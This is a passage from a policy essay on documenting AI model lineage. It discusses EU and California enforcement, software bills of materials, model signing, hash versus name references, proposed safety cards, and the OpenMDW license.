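The Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), it can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

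The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers, sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened a reporting channel for companies that build on other developers' models. A company that suspects that a model has an undisclosed parent could use that channel, but only if the model's provider had a duty to document the parent.

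The AI Office prefers discussion to punishment. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Office expects to use its formal powers when talks with a company fall short. In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about safety incidents, not lineage. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also summarizes an open letter urging the EU to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. The signatories complain that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about matters such as compute, which the one-third test relies on providers to report.

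Enforcement capacity is also limited. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect. They are unlikely to spend much time on fine-tunes by small developers, but they may have longer to pursue a hidden parent model discovered late. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules under which certain investigative steps would restart the five-year limit on fines, up to a maximum of ten years.

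### California's compute threshold

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on January 1, 2026. As Chae and colleagues explain, it requires large developers to publish a protocol for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The act covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue of more than $500 million.

The compute threshold is almost 140 times the compute assumed for model A in the example above. Chae and colleagues conclude that the law doesn't cover most open-weight models, because the few models known or projected to exceed the threshold were closed. Training runs keep growing, so some base models may cross the threshold, but a hobbyist's fine-tune won't meet the revenue condition however capable its parent is. A risk protocol also differs from a lineage record, since it could describe how a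 company tests its models without naming any model's parent.

### Machine-readable parts lists

The House chairs who investigated Cursor recommended a bill of materials for AI. Companies already use machine-readable bills of materials to list the components of ordinary software. If someone finds a flaw in a widely used software library, a company can search these lists to learn which of its products contain the library. A similar search could find every product that contains a descendant of model A.

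Two software standards now also cover models. One is SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, which has an AI profile with entries for a model's type, training, limitations and safety assessment. SPDX describes each item separately and records relationships between them, such as "B descends from A". It also distinguishes a component's *declared* license from its *concluded* license, the one the record's author believes applies after checking. For model B, the declared license would be Apache-2.0 and the concluded license might be A's company license. Hugging Face's single `license` field can't record both.

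The CycloneDX standard has a machine-learning bill of materials that treats a model as a component with its own model card. The component's "pedigree" section can list its ancestors and describe the changes made to them.

Cryptographic signing lets a recipient check whether a model's files have changed since the publisher signed them. The publisher's software computes a hash for every file in the model's folder, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest with a secret key. The recipient checks the signature with the publisher's public key, and recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifest.

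The table compares what each record can contain. In both bills of materials, the entries for lineage are optional.

| Record | Parent | Change made | License | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPDX with AI profile | Yes | Yes, mostly as free text | Yes, declared and concluded | Yes |
| CycloneDX machine-learning bill of materials | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model signature | No | No | No | Yes, for every signed file |
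| EU documentation form | Name and version | Yes | Yes | Where available |

Either bill of materials could describe the whole chain from A to D, but the main difficulty is getting accurate information to put in it. Jewitt and colleagues point out that such standards assume the license information exists and is reliable. A program that builds a bill of materials from B's model card would copy "Apache-2.0" into the declared license, with no basis for recording anything else.

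Existing information can also disappear at the next step. Jewitt and colleagues report that when a dataset had both its license text and a copyright notice, only 27.59% of the models trained on it kept the notice. A parts list will help an investigator only if the next developer's software copies it forward and adds to it.

### What a signature leaves open

A valid signature proves that the key holder signed those exact files, but not how the files were made. B's developer could fine-tune A, write on the model card that B was trained from scratch, and sign both the weights and the card. Every signature check would succeed because the files are the ones B's developer published.

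The signature would still have some value in a dispute. It would tie the false statement to a key, so B's developer couldn't easily blame a hacker or a careless reposter. If the key belonged to a known company, an investigator would know whom to question.

Proving that one model descends from another takes evidence from someone other than the developer, or a process that others can repeat. A cloud company that ran the fine-tuning could sign a statement listing the hashes of the input and output files. That would be stronger evidence than the developer's word, but the company would also have to confirm that the training program actually used the input files. Many quantized copies can be checked more simply. If the copy's maker recorded the exact tool and settings, anyone could repeat the conversion on the source model and check whether the result's hash matches the copy's.

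### Why names are weaker than hashes

Most existing lineage records identify a parent model by its account and repository name. In 2025, security researchers showed that this can be dangerous when an account disappears from a hub. Someone else could register the abandoned account name and upload different files under the same repository name, and any software that fetched the model by name would then load those files.

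The same trick would corrupt a lineage record. Suppose A's developer closed its account, and a stranger registered the account name and uploaded a different model as `model-a`. B's header would still contain `company-a/model-a`, and the link would work again, but it would lead to a model that B doesn't descend from. An auditor could test the new model, find no flaw, and wrongly clear B. If A's hash were on record, the auditor would see that the files had changed. A hash would also distinguish A's flawed weights from a repaired version under the same name.

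Hashes have the opposite weakness. Saving A's weights in another file format gives a completely different hash, even if every number stays the same. Similar models don't have similar hashes either, so nobody can tell from D's hash that it descends from A. A good record therefore needs both the name, which people can read and search for, and the hash, which identifies the exact files the name referred to at the time.

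### A safety card and a stricter license

After auditing 500 popular models, Chae and colleagues proposed changes to model cards, use policies and licenses together. Their safety card first identifies the model and its intended uses, then covers its heritage. The developer names the base model and its version or checkpoint, and describes any merging, continued pretraining or architectural changes.

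A separate part of the card covers models that influenced the new one without supplying its weights. The developer names them, states whether they were used to generate training examples, answer prompts for distillation or judge outputs, and estimates what share of the data came from them. For DeepSeek's distilled models, Llama or Qwen would go in the first part and R1 in the second. The second part would therefore record teacher models, which `base_model` does not cover.

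The card then records what Chae and colleagues call alignment provenance, or how the developer trained the model to behave. For each stage of training, the developer enters whether the feedback came from people, another AI model or both. If an AI model supplied feedback, the developer also names that model and gives the share of its judgments that people checked. Someone who later found a dangerous bias in the judging model would know which other models to test.

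The developer of a derivative must update or replace the card. The developer may refer to the parent's card but not copy it word for word. The card also carries a warning that safety results apply only to the release the developer tested. That limit is the right default, given how much safeguards varied among derivatives of a single Llama model.

But the template has no entry for the parent's hash or license. B's developer could fill in every line correctly, and a reader would still have to follow the parent's name to A's page to learn that A's terms differ from Apache-2.0. Adding those two entries to the template would fix this.

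Chae and colleagues also want use policies to be standardized. The five they compare all forbid illegal acts, harm to others and deception, but each adds bans of its own. For example, Gemma's policy bans sexually explicit content, and Stable Diffusion's license bans medical and legal advice. A merge of models under different policies could inherit all of these bans, so a common list would make it much easier to work out which ones apply.

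Their revised Apache license would incorporate the use policy, which raises the private-law difficulties described earlier. It would also replace the original's copyright notice with the model card. Since Apache-2.0 requires redistributors to pass notices on, this change would presumably make keeping the lineage record with the model a condition of the license.

### OpenMDW

The Linux Foundation responded to the same mismatch between software licenses and AI models with OpenMDW, a permissive license it introduced in 2025. OpenMDW covers all the "Model Materials" a developer chooses to release, such as weights, architecture, code, documentation and data, so the developer can use one license instead of combining a software license with others for the data and documentation. Version 1.1, from May 2026, also addresses the model's outputs.

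The license has a modest but growing following. In *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape*, a post on the project's website, cross (2026) counted 48 groups of releases from 12 publishers by the end of August 2026. Adoption still depends on NVIDIA, which accounted for 30 of the 48. Other users include the American developers Arcee AI and Poolside and the Chinese institute BAAI. The count leaves out quantized copies and reposts by other people, so it can't be compared directly with the number of Apache-labeled models on the Hub.

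OpenMDW doesn't prevent license drift, but it makes the drift less harmful because a derivative that loses its license label has no use restrictions to lose. The same post reports that the Hub's metadata for one BAAI model had at times shown a different license, while the license file in the repository was OpenMDW. Anyone who copies incorrect metadata from the original model to a derivative will repeat the error.

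Under EU law, an OpenMDW model should meet the license conditions for the open-source exemption, but a model under Chae's license would qualify only if every ban in its use policy was proportionate to a serious risk.

### Required or voluntary records

The argument for mandatory records is strongest for companies with a reason to hide a parent model. Cursor had a detailed technical report ready to publish soon after Fynn's discovery, so it could have documented Kimi K2.5. A law can also cover services that never appear on a hub. Extending the duty to name a parent to every company that sells access to a modified model, whatever share of the compute it supplied, would be a very small burden on those companies.

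Hobbyists face a different balance between a model card's usefulness and the work of writing it. Chae and colleagues answer the objection that cards take too much work by noting that their readers are more expert than ordinary consumers, who tend to ignore long disclosures. This supports the card's usefulness to readers, but the card still takes as much work to write. One producer of uncensored models had about 1,800 repackaged copies of its work in circulation. If a full safety card took half an hour, documenting those copies would take 900 hours. Recording the parent's name, hash and license and the type of change would take the producer no time if the conversion software filled them in.

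A legal duty to record lineage could make some records worse. An auditor can treat an empty field as unknown, but a developer who has to fill it in may guess or accept whatever a template supplies. The Apache-2.0 labels that training software seems to have put on Llama fine-tunes show how easily this happens. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that developers have reasons to describe their models favorably, and suggest outside audits and checks by the hubs.

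Checking a declared parent is much easier than searching for an unknown one, because it takes a single comparison. The weight test by Zeng and colleagues takes less than 30 seconds on one graphics card. At that speed, checking all 243,502 fine-tunes in Wei's network would take one card about 85 days, or 100 cards less than a day. This estimate is rough, because the test was designed for language models and the calculation leaves out the time needed to load the files. The test would catch entries that named an unrelated model, but not those that named a sibling or grandparent instead of the parent, or no parent at all. Comparing the two models' license labels would not require their weights.

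Hugging Face is better placed than any government to require a minimal record, because it could refuse uploads that neither name a parent model nor state that there is none, and its rule would apply to uploaders in every country. Voluntary documentation can also become widespread when tools support it. In three established collections of software packages, one study cited by Jewitt and colleagues found incomplete license information in only 7% to 15% of packages. Licenses are documented less consistently on GitHub, where another study they cite found that 34% of repositories had no LICENSE file.

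Neither a law nor a hub's rule would reach everyone. The EU act formally applies to foreign providers, but an anonymous uploader with no assets or representative in Europe has little to fear from a fine. Hugging Face can't set conditions for ModelScope or for files that people exchange privately. To avoid driving uploaders to those channels, the compulsory part of a lineage record should contain only the few entries that software can fill in. It is reasonable to require fuller documentation from companies that sell or widely deploy a model.
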